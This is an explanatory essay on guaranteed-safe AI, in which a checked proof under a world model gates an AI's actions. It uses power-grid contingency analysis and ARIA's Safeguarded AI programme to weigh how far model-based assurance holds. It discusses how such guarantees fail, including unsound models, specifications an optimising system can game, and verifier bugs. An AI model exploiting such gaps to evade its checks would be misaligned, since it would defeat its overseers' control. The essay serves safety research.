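# Does the Record of Infrastructure Failures Support or Undermine Safety Guarantees Based on Models?

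## How power grids are run on models, and the proposal to guarantee AI in a similar way

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines, transformers and substations that carries electricity from power stations to the towns and factories that use it. Transmission system operators, which run these networks, cannot switch off a major line just to find out whether the rest of the grid would cope, so they use a mathematical model of the grid. Every few minutes, a control-room computer removes one component from the model, calculates how the others would fare, and repeats this for each component on a list. Operators have relied on this routine for decades, and region-wide blackouts have been rare.

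Some AI researchers now want to make advanced AI safe in a similar way. Their proposal, called guaranteed-safe AI, would let an AI system act only after a separate program has checked a mathematical proof that the action stays within stated safety limits. The proof relies on a model of the system's surroundings. The proposal's backers chose grids as an early place to try it, and the history of grid operation is also evidence about what happens when people rely on a model for safety. That history includes decades of reliable operation as well as blackouts, and people can draw opposite lessons from it.

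### One operating cycle

Power stations must produce electricity at almost the same moment as customers use it, because the network stores very little. If production falls short, the frequency of the alternating current (50 cycles a second in Europe) starts to drop. Each line can also carry only a limited amount of power, because current heats the metal and a hot line sags towards the trees below.

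The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for running transmission systems in the European Union, legally requires each operator to monitor power flows, voltages, frequency, reserves, generation and load in real time. Operators may use meter readings or values that they calculate for the area they observe.

They need the calculated values because raw readings never quite agree. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The meters show 500 megawatts (MW) coming in, and 310 and 196 going out, for a total of 506. A substation cannot create power, so at least one meter is off. State estimation computes the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings. If the three meters are equally accurate, the best fit spreads the 6 MW disagreement evenly, giving 502 MW in, and 308 and 194 out.

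On a real grid the unknowns are the voltages at every node, both their size and their timing relative to one another. Call the whole list of them *x*; the flow on every line follows from it. The program searches for the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the i-th reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should show if the grid is in condition *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error, so less accurate meters count for less. Extra meters let the program catch large errors. If the 310 arrived as 31, the substation's three meters would show that something was wrong but not where, and a fourth meter at the far end of the line would locate the error. The functions hᵢ already contain a model, since they depend on assumptions about which lines are connected and what their electrical properties are.

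The computer then uses its estimate of the grid's present condition to simulate possible failures. Operators keep a list of contingencies, which are losses of a component, such as a line or a generator, that they plan for. The European Commission requires them to simulate these contingencies at least once every 15 minutes. They compare the results with the N-1 criterion (N components, less one), which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component on the list.

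### Three lines and a city

Suppose a city draws 900 MW over three identical lines, each with a limit of 400 MW. Each line carries 300 MW, which is within its limit. If one line is removed in the simulation, the other two must carry 450 MW each to meet the same demand. That is 50 MW over their limit, so the grid fails N-1 even though it works with all three lines. The city may import at most 800 MW, the amount two lines can carry, although three could carry 1,200 MW. An operator who distrusts the demand forecast or the line limits may keep a further margin and cap imports at, say, 760 MW.

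Real lines are seldom identical. Power divides among parallel lines according to how strongly each one impedes the flow, not how much spare capacity it has. Suppose three different lines share the 900 MW in the ratio 3:2:1.

| Line lost | Flow on A (limit 600 MW) | Flow on B (limit 500 MW) | Flow on C (limit 300 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 300 | 150 |
| A | – | 600 (over) | 300 (at limit) |
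| B | 675 (over) | – | 225 |
| C | 540 | 360 | – |

The loss of A is the worst case. To keep B at 500 MW if A fails, the operator must hold the import to 750 MW. Line C would then carry only 250 MW, which is 50 MW below its limit, and the operator could not use that spare capacity without rearranging the network. On a grid with thousands of lines, nobody can spot such results by eye, so control rooms depend on computing them.

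An operator can sometimes wait for a failure before acting on a simulated overload. The European Commission requires the grid to stay within limits after a listed contingency once the operator has taken its remedial actions. Lines take some minutes to overheat, so an operator with a fast generator inside the city might leave the import at 900 MW and plan to start the generator if a line failed. Under the regulation, as reprinted in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, the operator must act before a failure if it might not be able to carry out the remedy in time, or if the disturbance could spread to neighbouring grids. With the identical lines, the operator would then have to replace 100 MW of imports with 100 MW generated in the city.

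After a line actually fails, the operator has to recalculate the import limit for the lines that remain. Suppose the city was importing the permitted 800 MW when one of the three identical lines failed. The other two now carry 400 MW each, exactly their limit, and if either failed, the last one would have to carry 800 MW. N-1 therefore now allows an import of only 400 MW. The operator has to find the other 400 MW inside the city, or as a last resort disconnect customers, before a second line fails.

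Protective relays act faster than this cycle and without the control room. These devices measure current and voltage at one spot and open a circuit breaker within roughly a tenth of a second of a short circuit. Other relays cut off blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. They all follow fixed local rules and don't model the grid as a whole. The slower cycle is meant to ensure that the grid can keep running without whatever the relays disconnect, at least for the losses on the list. If a storm brings down two lines that share the same towers, the calculation has covered the event only if someone had listed the pair.

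### Guaranteed-safe AI in one grid action

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named a family of proposals that several of them had developed separately. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions after release differ from those in the test. Their alternative has three components, which the city with the identical lines can illustrate. Suppose an AI system controls a large battery in the city. Demand over the next 15 minutes will be between 770 and 820 MW, and the system proposes to discharge the battery at a steady 30 MW.

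The world model is a mathematical description of the action's effects, including any uncertainty about them. Here it contains the three lines, the rule by which flows divide, the battery's response and the range of demand. Nobody can predict exactly when people will turn on their kettles, so the model allows every value in the range, and the proof must hold for each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way, by describing a set of things people might do instead of making a single forecast. They also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. A model is sound if its range includes everything the real system can do, even if it is imprecise.

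The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For the battery, it could require that no line carry more than 400 MW at any moment in the 15 minutes, even after the loss of any one line. It would not cover whether the battery earns money. Engineers have already written down most of a grid's limits. Writing a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is far harder, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, because harm is vague and depends on many facts about the world.

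The verifier checks the proof. Demand is at most 820 MW and the battery supplies 30 MW, so the import is at most 790 MW. If a line is lost, each remaining line carries at most 395 MW, so the specification holds and the action goes ahead. If the AI system had proposed only 10 MW from the battery, the import could have reached 810 MW, putting 405 MW on each remaining line. No valid proof of safety would then exist, and the verifier would block the action.

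The AI system has to find a proof, which is hard. Checking the proof is comparatively easy, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. This is a large part of the proposal's appeal, because nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it arrived at 30 MW, as long as they trust the checker, the specification and the world model.

The strictest guarantee is a full proof that a system meets its specification, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a reliable upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They grade each component by how much safety it would give. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a standard set of tests at level 2. They regard only the guarantees from the top three levels as strong. Their scale for world models starts at level 0, where there is no model and the assumptions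 are buried in the training data. It rises through black-box simulators and models that experts have audited to level 4, a model formally verified as a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires a specification that holds in every possible world. One system may combine levels, and a grid controller would probably have to, with a rigorous model of its machinery and a looser one of the people around it.

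Guaranteed-safe AI clearly resembles a control room, but it differs in two ways. An N-1 study checks every failure on its list, but only from one estimated condition of the grid, while the battery's proof covers a range of conditions. In a control room, a person also uses the study to decide what to do, whereas in guaranteed-safe AI the machine can't act unless its action passes the check.

### Why grids were an early candidate

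*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives eight worked examples, from self-driving cars to the screening of synthetic DNA, but none is a power grid. The suggestion to apply the method to grids came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the thesis of a £59m ARIA programme that he directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 7 August, sought teams to apply the method in particular fields, such as energy networks.

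Dalrymple (2025) made the fullest case for using AI on power grids in a June 2025 essay, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. It began with two recent failures. A blackout in Spain and Portugal that April killed at least eight people and, by his estimate, caused billions of euros in damage. A few weeks earlier, a substation fire had closed Heathrow airport for a day, disrupting more than 1,300 flights and costing tens of millions. He also argued that grids are expensive to run on ordinary days. Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. He wrote that operators do not know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they act cautiously, keeping fossil-fuel plants ready and wasting renewable energy. He argued that a controller that continuously monitored all the data could run the grid closer to its true limits and detect trouble sooner.

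But Dalrymple did not think passing tests was enough to justify putting such a controller in charge of the grid. Tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible situations and prove nothing about the rest. A system might handle every equipment failure in the trial and still fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Fixing the faults that testers find can also create new ones. For instance, a rule against shutting down a power plant at times of high demand could block a necessary emergency shutdown. Dalrymple therefore wanted engineers to express requirements mathematically, such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power. The AI system would have to prove that its actions met these requirements, and a separate proof-checker would have to confirm the proof before deployment. Operators would then keep checking that the real grid still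 matched the model.

The examples support the proposal unevenly. For Heathrow, Dalrymple proposes a system that detects ageing oil and worn insulation in a transformer. This is prediction, and a proof about a controller's actions would do little to stop a neglected transformer from catching fire. The Spanish authorities were still investigating the blackout when he wrote. Some of the £3 billion balancing cost would be unavoidable on any grid, and he doesn't estimate how much a proven controller would save. The economic argument also partly conflicts with the safety argument, because if the benefit comes from running the grid nearer to its limits, the controller will reduce the margin that now protects the grid against errors in the model.

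ARIA funded work on grids. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), an April announcement, describes SAGEflex, one of nine application teams. The project concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that will join the British grid over the next decade. Small shifts in when they draw power could free as much capacity as several large power plants. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* explains that a central dispatcher cannot direct all these devices because doing so would take too much computation and communication. An alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many small controllers learn by trial and error to act locally and still work together. Grid companies have not adopted it, and Thomas Morstyn, who leads the project, calls the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry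 adoption".

*ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's research group, PSAL Oxford, lists three aims: a set of test problems, a software platform and a link to ARIA's proof-checking workflow. The key outputs listed so far, both from 2026, are a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping their own power. Both are useful to a grid operator, but neither entry reports a proof-checked controller.

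### The programme's change of course

By then the programme around SAGEflex had changed direction. In the original plan, one part would build mathematical tools, another would give £18m to a non-profit body to develop the machine learning that the workflow needed, and a third would apply the results in fields such as energy. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than he had foreseen, and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without a dedicated team. For a first demonstration he favoured a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet, including those of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme's interest in grids was now more on defending them against hackers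 than on having AI run them.

ARIA then cut back the applications part of the programme. According to its web page *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones, including SAGEflex, run to their scheduled end, with possible extensions for a few. Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

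In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason for the change. The founders had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a proof-checking gatekeeper, but timely international consensus on that now looked less likely. She moved the £18m into tools and made cybersecurity the first field of application. Energy remains among the later fields, and an appendix mentions dispatch, forecasting and transmission planning. For automated control of physical systems, the thesis describes a main controller, a backup controller, and a runtime monitor that checks whether observations still agree with the model. The certificate would cover all three together.

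Ammann is more open about the mathematical difficulty than the 2025 essay. She writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and she hopes instead to use certificates that a machine learns and a small program checks. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl. If an engineer can show that this quantity always falls until the system settles, that proves the system is stable without tracing every path it might take.

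In line with its new thesis, ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, on targets that range from containing AI agents to code on Android devices. A later version of ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, invites further proposals on a rolling basis from teams that will work in eight-week cycles while a specialist partner attacks whatever they have verified. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5m to £3.5m per team and a cut-off of 31 October 2026. ARIA still named grid balancing as a possible demonstration when it announced the eight projects, but the programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year. ARIA has not announced a proven AI controller on a working grid, so for now the evidence about grids has to come from how people already run them.

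### Two readings of the record

The record can be read as support for the method. Operators have relied on models to run a dangerous and complicated system for decades, and large failures have been rare. On this reading, guarantees for AI would extend a trustworthy practice, using proofs where control rooms now use simulations.

On the other reading, the rare failures are what matter, because they occur when real conditions fall outside the range where the operator's model is accurate, and a guarantee based on the model gives no protection there. Operators can restore a grid after a blackout, but a failure of that kind in advanced AI could be the catastrophe the guarantee was meant to rule out.

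## What a guarantee based on a model claims

A guarantee based on a model states that if the world model is sound throughout the deployment, the probability that the AI system violates its safety specification is at most d, the figure on the certificate. The guarantee sets no bound on that probability if the model is unsound.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model formally as a function. It takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. A single distribution would be an ordinary forecast. A set covers the case where several forecasts are possible and nobody knows which is right. The strictest guarantee requires the verifier to show that even the worst of them is acceptable:

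P(violation) ≤ d for every distribution P that the model allows

Soundness means that the true distribution is in the set. Whatever holds for every member of the set then holds for the real system, so the real system's probability of violation is also at most d. For the city's battery, d was zero, and that bound applied to the battery and its model together. In ARIA's programme, as Dalrymple describes it, a certificate likewise covers "a controller composed with a world model".

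### Four ways harm can still occur

The model may be unsound. Suppose a repair has slightly changed one of the city's three lines, so that it takes 53% of the power when only one other line is left. The line then carries 419 MW instead of the 395 MW in the proof, which puts it over the limit. After an outage, investigators could find this error by comparing the recorded flows with the range the model allowed. One reliable reading outside that range is enough to show that the model was unsound.

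The specification may omit a harm. The battery's specification limits the power on each line but doesn't mention voltage, so a discharge that damaged equipment through high voltage would satisfy it. An outage would expose an omitted harm that caused it, but not slow wear inside the battery or higher bills. Dalrymple and colleagues expect omissions to matter more as AI systems get better at planning. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises against the measure, which is known as Goodhart's law.

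The verifier may accept a proof it should have rejected. A short proof checker is less likely to contain a bug, but it still has to run on real hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. An outage alone wouldn't indicate a checking error, but investigators could look for one by running the same proof through a second, independently written checker.

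Operators may also use the system outside the certified conditions. The battery's proof assumed three working lines and demand of no more than 820 MW. On a hot evening with one line down for maintenance, both assumptions may fail. Investigators could confirm this afterwards from the control room's logs, but only if someone had written the conditions down. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the learned world models in current AI systems often don't include such conditions. A model can predict what comes next very well while its assumptions, uncertainty bounds and operating limits are kept elsewhere, perhaps in a simulator or a safety document that sets the limits differently. Zou's example is a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain visibility and road conditions. The car has to detect when those conditions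 no longer hold and work out what that means for safe driving.

An edge failure is one that occurs because real conditions left the range in which the operator's model was true. Either the altered line or the hot evening could cause one. In both cases the proof remains valid, because it established only that the system is safe if the premise holds. If an engineer reran the checker the morning after the blackout, it would accept the certificate again. A stricter checker would not have helped, because the premise was false.

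### How much risk is left

To put a number on the total risk, suppose that the specification covers every harm that matters and the checker makes no mistakes. Count any use outside the certified conditions as a case of an unsound model. Harm then occurs either while the model is sound or while it is unsound:

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm given sound) + P(unsound) × P(harm given unsound)

The guarantee limits P(harm given sound) to d, so

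P(harm) ≤ P(sound) × d + P(unsound) × P(harm given unsound)

Suppose the certified chance of harm is d = 1 in a million if the model is sound. The engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is unsound at some point in the deployment, and a 1 in 10 chance of harm if it is. The sound case adds 0.999 × 0.000001, or just under 1 in a million, to the total chance of harm. The unsound case adds 0.001 × 0.1, or 100 in a million. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the certified figure.

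| Change to the example | Total risk, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 101 in a million |
| d falls to 1 in a billion | 100 in a million |
| P(unsound) falls to 1 in 10,000 | 11 in a million |
| P(harm given unsound) falls to 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger reduces the total by about 1%. A better model reduces it by almost 90%, and so does anything that makes a modelling error less likely to lead to harm, such as margins, runtime monitors and backup controllers. If harm occurs in the original example, and the limits are close to the true probabilities, the odds are about a hundred to one that the model was unsound.

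Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance of model error in the guarantee, and give a simple formula for doing so. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a system proven safe for n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step lasts 15 minutes, a year has about 35,000 steps. With ε at 1 in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.6% chance of a safe year. To get the remaining risk down to 1 in 1,000, ε would have to be about 1 in 35 million. The formula is pessimistic, since it treats every model error as a safety violation. A bigger difficulty is that someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because the proof doesn't provide it.

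### The general argument about very small probabilities

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this argument about scientific risk assessments in general. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is right. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total probability is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The same reasoning applies to a report that rules out the catastrophe, and so to a certificate with d = 0.

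Ord and colleagues looked at how often experts get things wrong, which gives some idea of whether chances like 1 in 1,000 are realistic. Journals retract very few biomedical papers, but one statistical model estimates that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. These rates are at best a rough guide to the chance that a grid model is unsound. A control room checks its model against meter readings every few minutes, unlike a published paper, but operators also depend on the model through every storm and repair.

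Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The probability that an argument is sound is then

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Each kind of error has happened in serious work. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

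Machine-checked proofs deal mainly with the last term. They could make calculation errors very rare, which is useful because even small chances of error add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider in the United States used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would leave a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. But a proof checker can't find a reaction that is missing from the model. A world model verified against physical law would address that kind of error too, though it would still depend on the physics being right.

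The collider analysis did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still stood. An unsound argument does not always lead to harm, and P(harm given unsound) is often the hardest number to estimate.

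Extra uncertainty can raise an estimate of 1 in a billion far more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already almost zero. Ord and colleagues agree that in general it could move an estimate in either direction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. When the estimate is that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

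Some safety cases still have value despite this argument. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the reasoning fails together. The published case against a black-hole disaster combines arguments in this way. Black holes that small should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they are stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For a grid or an AI system, the equivalent would be a second safety argument that did not use the same world model.

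### A model can be sound without being exact

Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues argue that the model behind a safety guarantee has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. This is their reply to the many people who doubt guaranteed-safe AI because they think the world is too complicated to model. Suppose an operator wants to know how hot a power line will be tomorrow afternoon. A forecast of exactly 61°C is almost certainly wrong, but a forecast of "below 75°C" may well be right. If the line is safe up to 80°C, the second forecast is precise enough for the proof.

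In a sound overapproximation, the engineer replaces the real system with a simpler one and makes sure that every step the real system could take corresponds to a step in the simpler one. The simpler system may also include steps that could never happen. These extra steps make the model less precise, but they can't make a false guarantee pass, whereas a missing step can.

The bounds can handle uncertainty with or without probabilities. Suppose weather records show that 2% of winter evenings are very cold. The operator can put that probability into the model. A new data centre may draw anything from 0 to 100 MW, and nobody has any basis for saying how likely each level is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. If the grid exceeds its limit only when the evening is very cold and the data centre draws more than 60 MW, the guaranteed bound on the risk is 2% per winter evening, since the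 data centre might run at full power on every very cold evening. An analyst who assumed without evidence that all levels between 0 and 100 MW were equally likely, whatever the weather, would get a lower figure of 0.8%.

The battery's proof handled people's behaviour in the same way, through its range of demand. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI systems can pose the most worrying dangers only if they can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that the world is predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every action the system might take and everything that might follow.

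### How wide can the bounds be?

Wider bounds make a model more likely to be sound, but they make it harder to prove anything. Suppose the city's demand is now at most 775 MW and can rise by at most 3 MW a minute. After 15 minutes it is at most 820 MW, the figure in the battery's proof. If the battery can supply up to 50 MW, the city stays within its 800 MW import limit as long as demand is at most 850 MW. Under the model, demand is guaranteed to stay within that level for 25 minutes. After an hour the upper bound is 955 MW, so no battery setting is provably safe, even if real demand has hardly moved.

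A cautious engineer might double the assumed rate of increase to 6 MW a minute. The guarantee would then last only 12.5 minutes, so the verifier would block every plan for the full 15 minutes, including safe ones. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues, which stops the bounds from growing indefinitely. That works for a battery if the operator can complete a new proof within 12.5 minutes and has a safe fallback if no proof exists.

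Caution about common causes can weaken a guarantee even more. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the standard rule that if two independent components each have a 1 in n chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in n². For two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000, that gives 1 in a million. But one flood or one software update might disable both. An engineer who refuses to assume independence can guarantee only that the chance of both failing is at most 1 in 1,000.

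Bounds on human behavior may have to be so wide that they are useless. A model in which a person might do anything at all after talking to a chatbot would be sound with respect to that person, but almost no conversation would be provably safe. Bounds for power grids are much easier to set because physics and equipment ratings limit what can happen, but somebody still has to choose the bound of 3 MW a minute. Replacing an exact forecast with a range makes the premise more likely to be true, but it doesn't prove it.

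### Proofs about symbols and facts about the world

Some critics object that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers formally verified software for the spacecraft that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, to show that bugs would not make the software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer's transistors would work. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash, either. The critics think engineers can only estimate how a physical system will behave and should not call the estimate a guarantee. Even with a proof about a machine's design, the buyer would still have to check whether the machine they received matched the design.

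Defenders of the method answer that physics already provides very reliable symbols. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by two of those colleagues, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, on deriving guarantees from physical law. Present theories don't cover everything, but they are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions on Earth, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Engineers can also design machines to be easy to prove things about, which is much less demanding than proving things about existing machines.

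A proof doesn't always require a detailed simulation either, as Lyapunov functions show. Take a 1 kg weight on a frictionless spring whose force is k times its stretch x, with k = 100 newtons per metre. The Lyapunov function here is the energy, ½mv² + ½kx², which never changes. If the weight passes the midpoint at 2 metres a second, the energy is 2 joules, so the stretch can never exceed 20 centimetres. But real springs follow this force law only up to a point. If this one bends permanently at 15 centimetres, the weight will ruin it, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

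Critics reply that most engineering models are more like the spring than fundamental physics. Engineers cannot calculate from quantum theory how a transformer will age, so they rely on approximations tested under particular conditions. Large neural networks may not have any quantity as convenient as the spring's energy. To match the proof to the machine, Dalrymple and colleagues propose building up from simple sensors, memory and processors that reliably reveal tampering and have their own physics-based proofs. That would leave less to take on trust, but someone would still have to inspect the parts.

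Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over a system without an explicit model, and it is most useful where people can test the assumptions before anything goes wrong. An engineer can stretch a spring in a laboratory to find where it bends, but nobody can deliberately push a national grid to the point where its model fails.

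## The argument that decades of reliable operation support the method

People who think the grid record supports guaranteed-safe AI rely on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators run power grids on mathematical models.
2. Grids run in this way rarely suffer large failures.
3. The models are a main reason why large failures are rare.
4. So model-based assurance, meaning confidence in safety that comes from calculation or proof within a model, works for large and uncertain physical systems.

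The first premise is true, since a control room needs its model to estimate the grid's condition and set import limits. The claims that failures are rare and that models are the reason need evidence. Reliable operation could have other causes, just as a driver with a satnav may have a clean record mainly because she watches the road.

### How rarely grids fail

Most power cuts start on the lower-voltage wires that run along streets, where a fallen branch can black out a few hundred homes. Many of these wires are the only supply to the homes they serve, so no N-1 rule protects those homes. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average American customer goes without power for about two hours a year, excluding hurricanes and other major events. Including those events, the average was about eleven hours in 2024. Storms also do much of their damage to local networks. Someone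 who has had ten power cuts in ten years has therefore learned very little about whether contingency simulation works on the transmission grid.

Planners in most of North America aim for the bulk power system (the large power stations and the transmission grid) to run short of generation on no more than one day in ten years. They simulate many years of weather, demand and breakdowns, count the days on which supply falls short, and add capacity until the average is 0.1 days a year. Great Britain's standard is three hours a year. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, the North American standard allows only 0.3 hours a year.

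In a shortage, operators usually cut off a small share of customers in turn. Suppose a three-hour shortage happens once in ten years, and 5% of customers are without power at any given time during it. The average customer then loses 0.1 × 180 × 0.05 = 0.9 minutes a year, compared with about 120 minutes from everyday faults in the American figures.

But the planning standard is a target, and planners use a simulation to check that they meet it, so citing it as proof that models work would be circular. The standard also covers only whether there is enough generation, and a grid with plenty of power stations can still collapse if its lines fail one after another.

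Line outages that customers never notice are better evidence. Lightning, ice and worn equipment regularly knock out transmission lines, and the remaining lines carry the extra power. Each time, the grid passes a real test of N-1. If a large grid lost a major line 500 times a year for 20 years without a widespread blackout, it would have passed 10,000 such tests, a record few other machines of that size could match.

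*NESO's North Hyde report*, the UK government's response to the investigation of the Heathrow substation fire, also calls the likelihood of a complete loss of power in Great Britain low. This is a judgement about the future, and it can't be checked against a count of past total blackouts because Great Britain has never had one.

A count of blackouts also leaves out near misses. According to Energy Live News, whistleblowers allege that Britain only narrowly escaped a major disruption during extreme heat in June 2026. They also allege that senior staff at the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, interfered with operating decisions and with the records of them. NESO denies that the grid was insecure and says no customers lost supply. *Performance Panel's end-scheme report on NESO's Business Plan 3 performance* (2026) leaves these events to a regulatory review that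 opened on 17 July. The heatwave counts as a success either way, but if the allegations are true, it suggests that the grid sometimes avoids blackouts by luck.

With that reservation, the second premise is reasonable, because widespread failures of transmission grids are rare compared with the number of component losses that could have started one.

### A sector that already plans for bad cases

The argument also has support from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that AI systems need more formal structure as they gain the power to act without people. They compare supply chains, transport, hospitals and power grids, and conclude that grids already come closest to working this way.

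Their reason is that grid operators don't aim for good results on average. They keep to explicit invariants, which are conditions that must hold at all times: supply equals demand, flows and voltages stay within limits, and the system remains stable after any credible contingency. Planners go further with N-1-1 studies. They remove one component from the model, allow the operator's prescribed corrections, and then remove another. Dai and colleagues describe this as minimax reasoning that has become part of the industry's institutions. In its general form, a planner looks for

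min over θ of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[C(θ, x)]

Here θ is the planner's decision, x is the outcome, C is the resulting cost, and 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions around the best forecast. The planner chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in the set. Guaranteed-safe AI uses a similar set, but its verifier only has to confirm that the chance of harm stays below a fixed bound under every distribution in it.

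The N-1 criterion is a simpler version of the same idea. In the city with three unequal lines, the worst single failure was the loss of line A, which limited imports to 750 MW. The operator keeps to that limit all year, although all three lines are working nearly all the time and could together carry 900 MW.

This makes the analogy between grids and guaranteed-safe AI closer than it might look, but it doesn't show that worst-case planning is the reason grids are reliable. *Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual article, and Dai and colleagues support their description of grids with reliability standards and planning rules instead of outage data. They also claim less for the method than the vindication argument needs. Their standard is to avoid catastrophe "within defined stress classes", so someone still has to define the right classes. They warn that a deterministic controller with the wrong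 invariants can spread its error faster. They also write that a good model is necessary but is not by itself evidence of safe operation, which also depends on monitoring, fallback plans and clear rules about who may decide what.

### How much credit the model deserves

At least three other things help keep a grid running. Margins leave room for error. Relays cut off short circuits without any model of the whole grid. Experienced operators notice when something looks wrong and act before they can explain why. Any of these might have produced much of the good record.

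The credit due to the model is the difference it makes:

P(survival with the model) − P(survival without it)

The operating record gives an estimate of only the first probability. The imaginary grid survived 10,000 line losses in 20 years. If demand was so low during 9,800 of them that the grid would have coped whatever the operators did, and experienced staff using rules of thumb would have kept it safe in another 150, then the model made the difference in 50 cases, or 0.5% of the total.

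Fifty widespread blackouts in 20 years would be intolerable, so a model that prevents them is worth its cost even if it rarely makes a difference. But the evidence for the model is smaller than it appears. On these figures, an advocate who cites 10,000 successful tests is counting 9,950 that the grid would have passed without the model. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so nobody knows whether it prevented 50 blackouts, 500 or 5.

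To find out how much contingency simulation contributes to reliability, researchers would need two similar grids, one with simulation and one without. No operator would switch off its simulations for a few years to provide the comparison. Comparing countries is difficult too, because those with good control-room software also tend to have newer equipment and better-trained staff. Comparing periods has the same problem. After a blackout in 1965 cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, utilities formed regional reliability councils, agreed on common rules and brought more computers into their control rooms. A fall in blackouts afterwards could be due to any of these changes.

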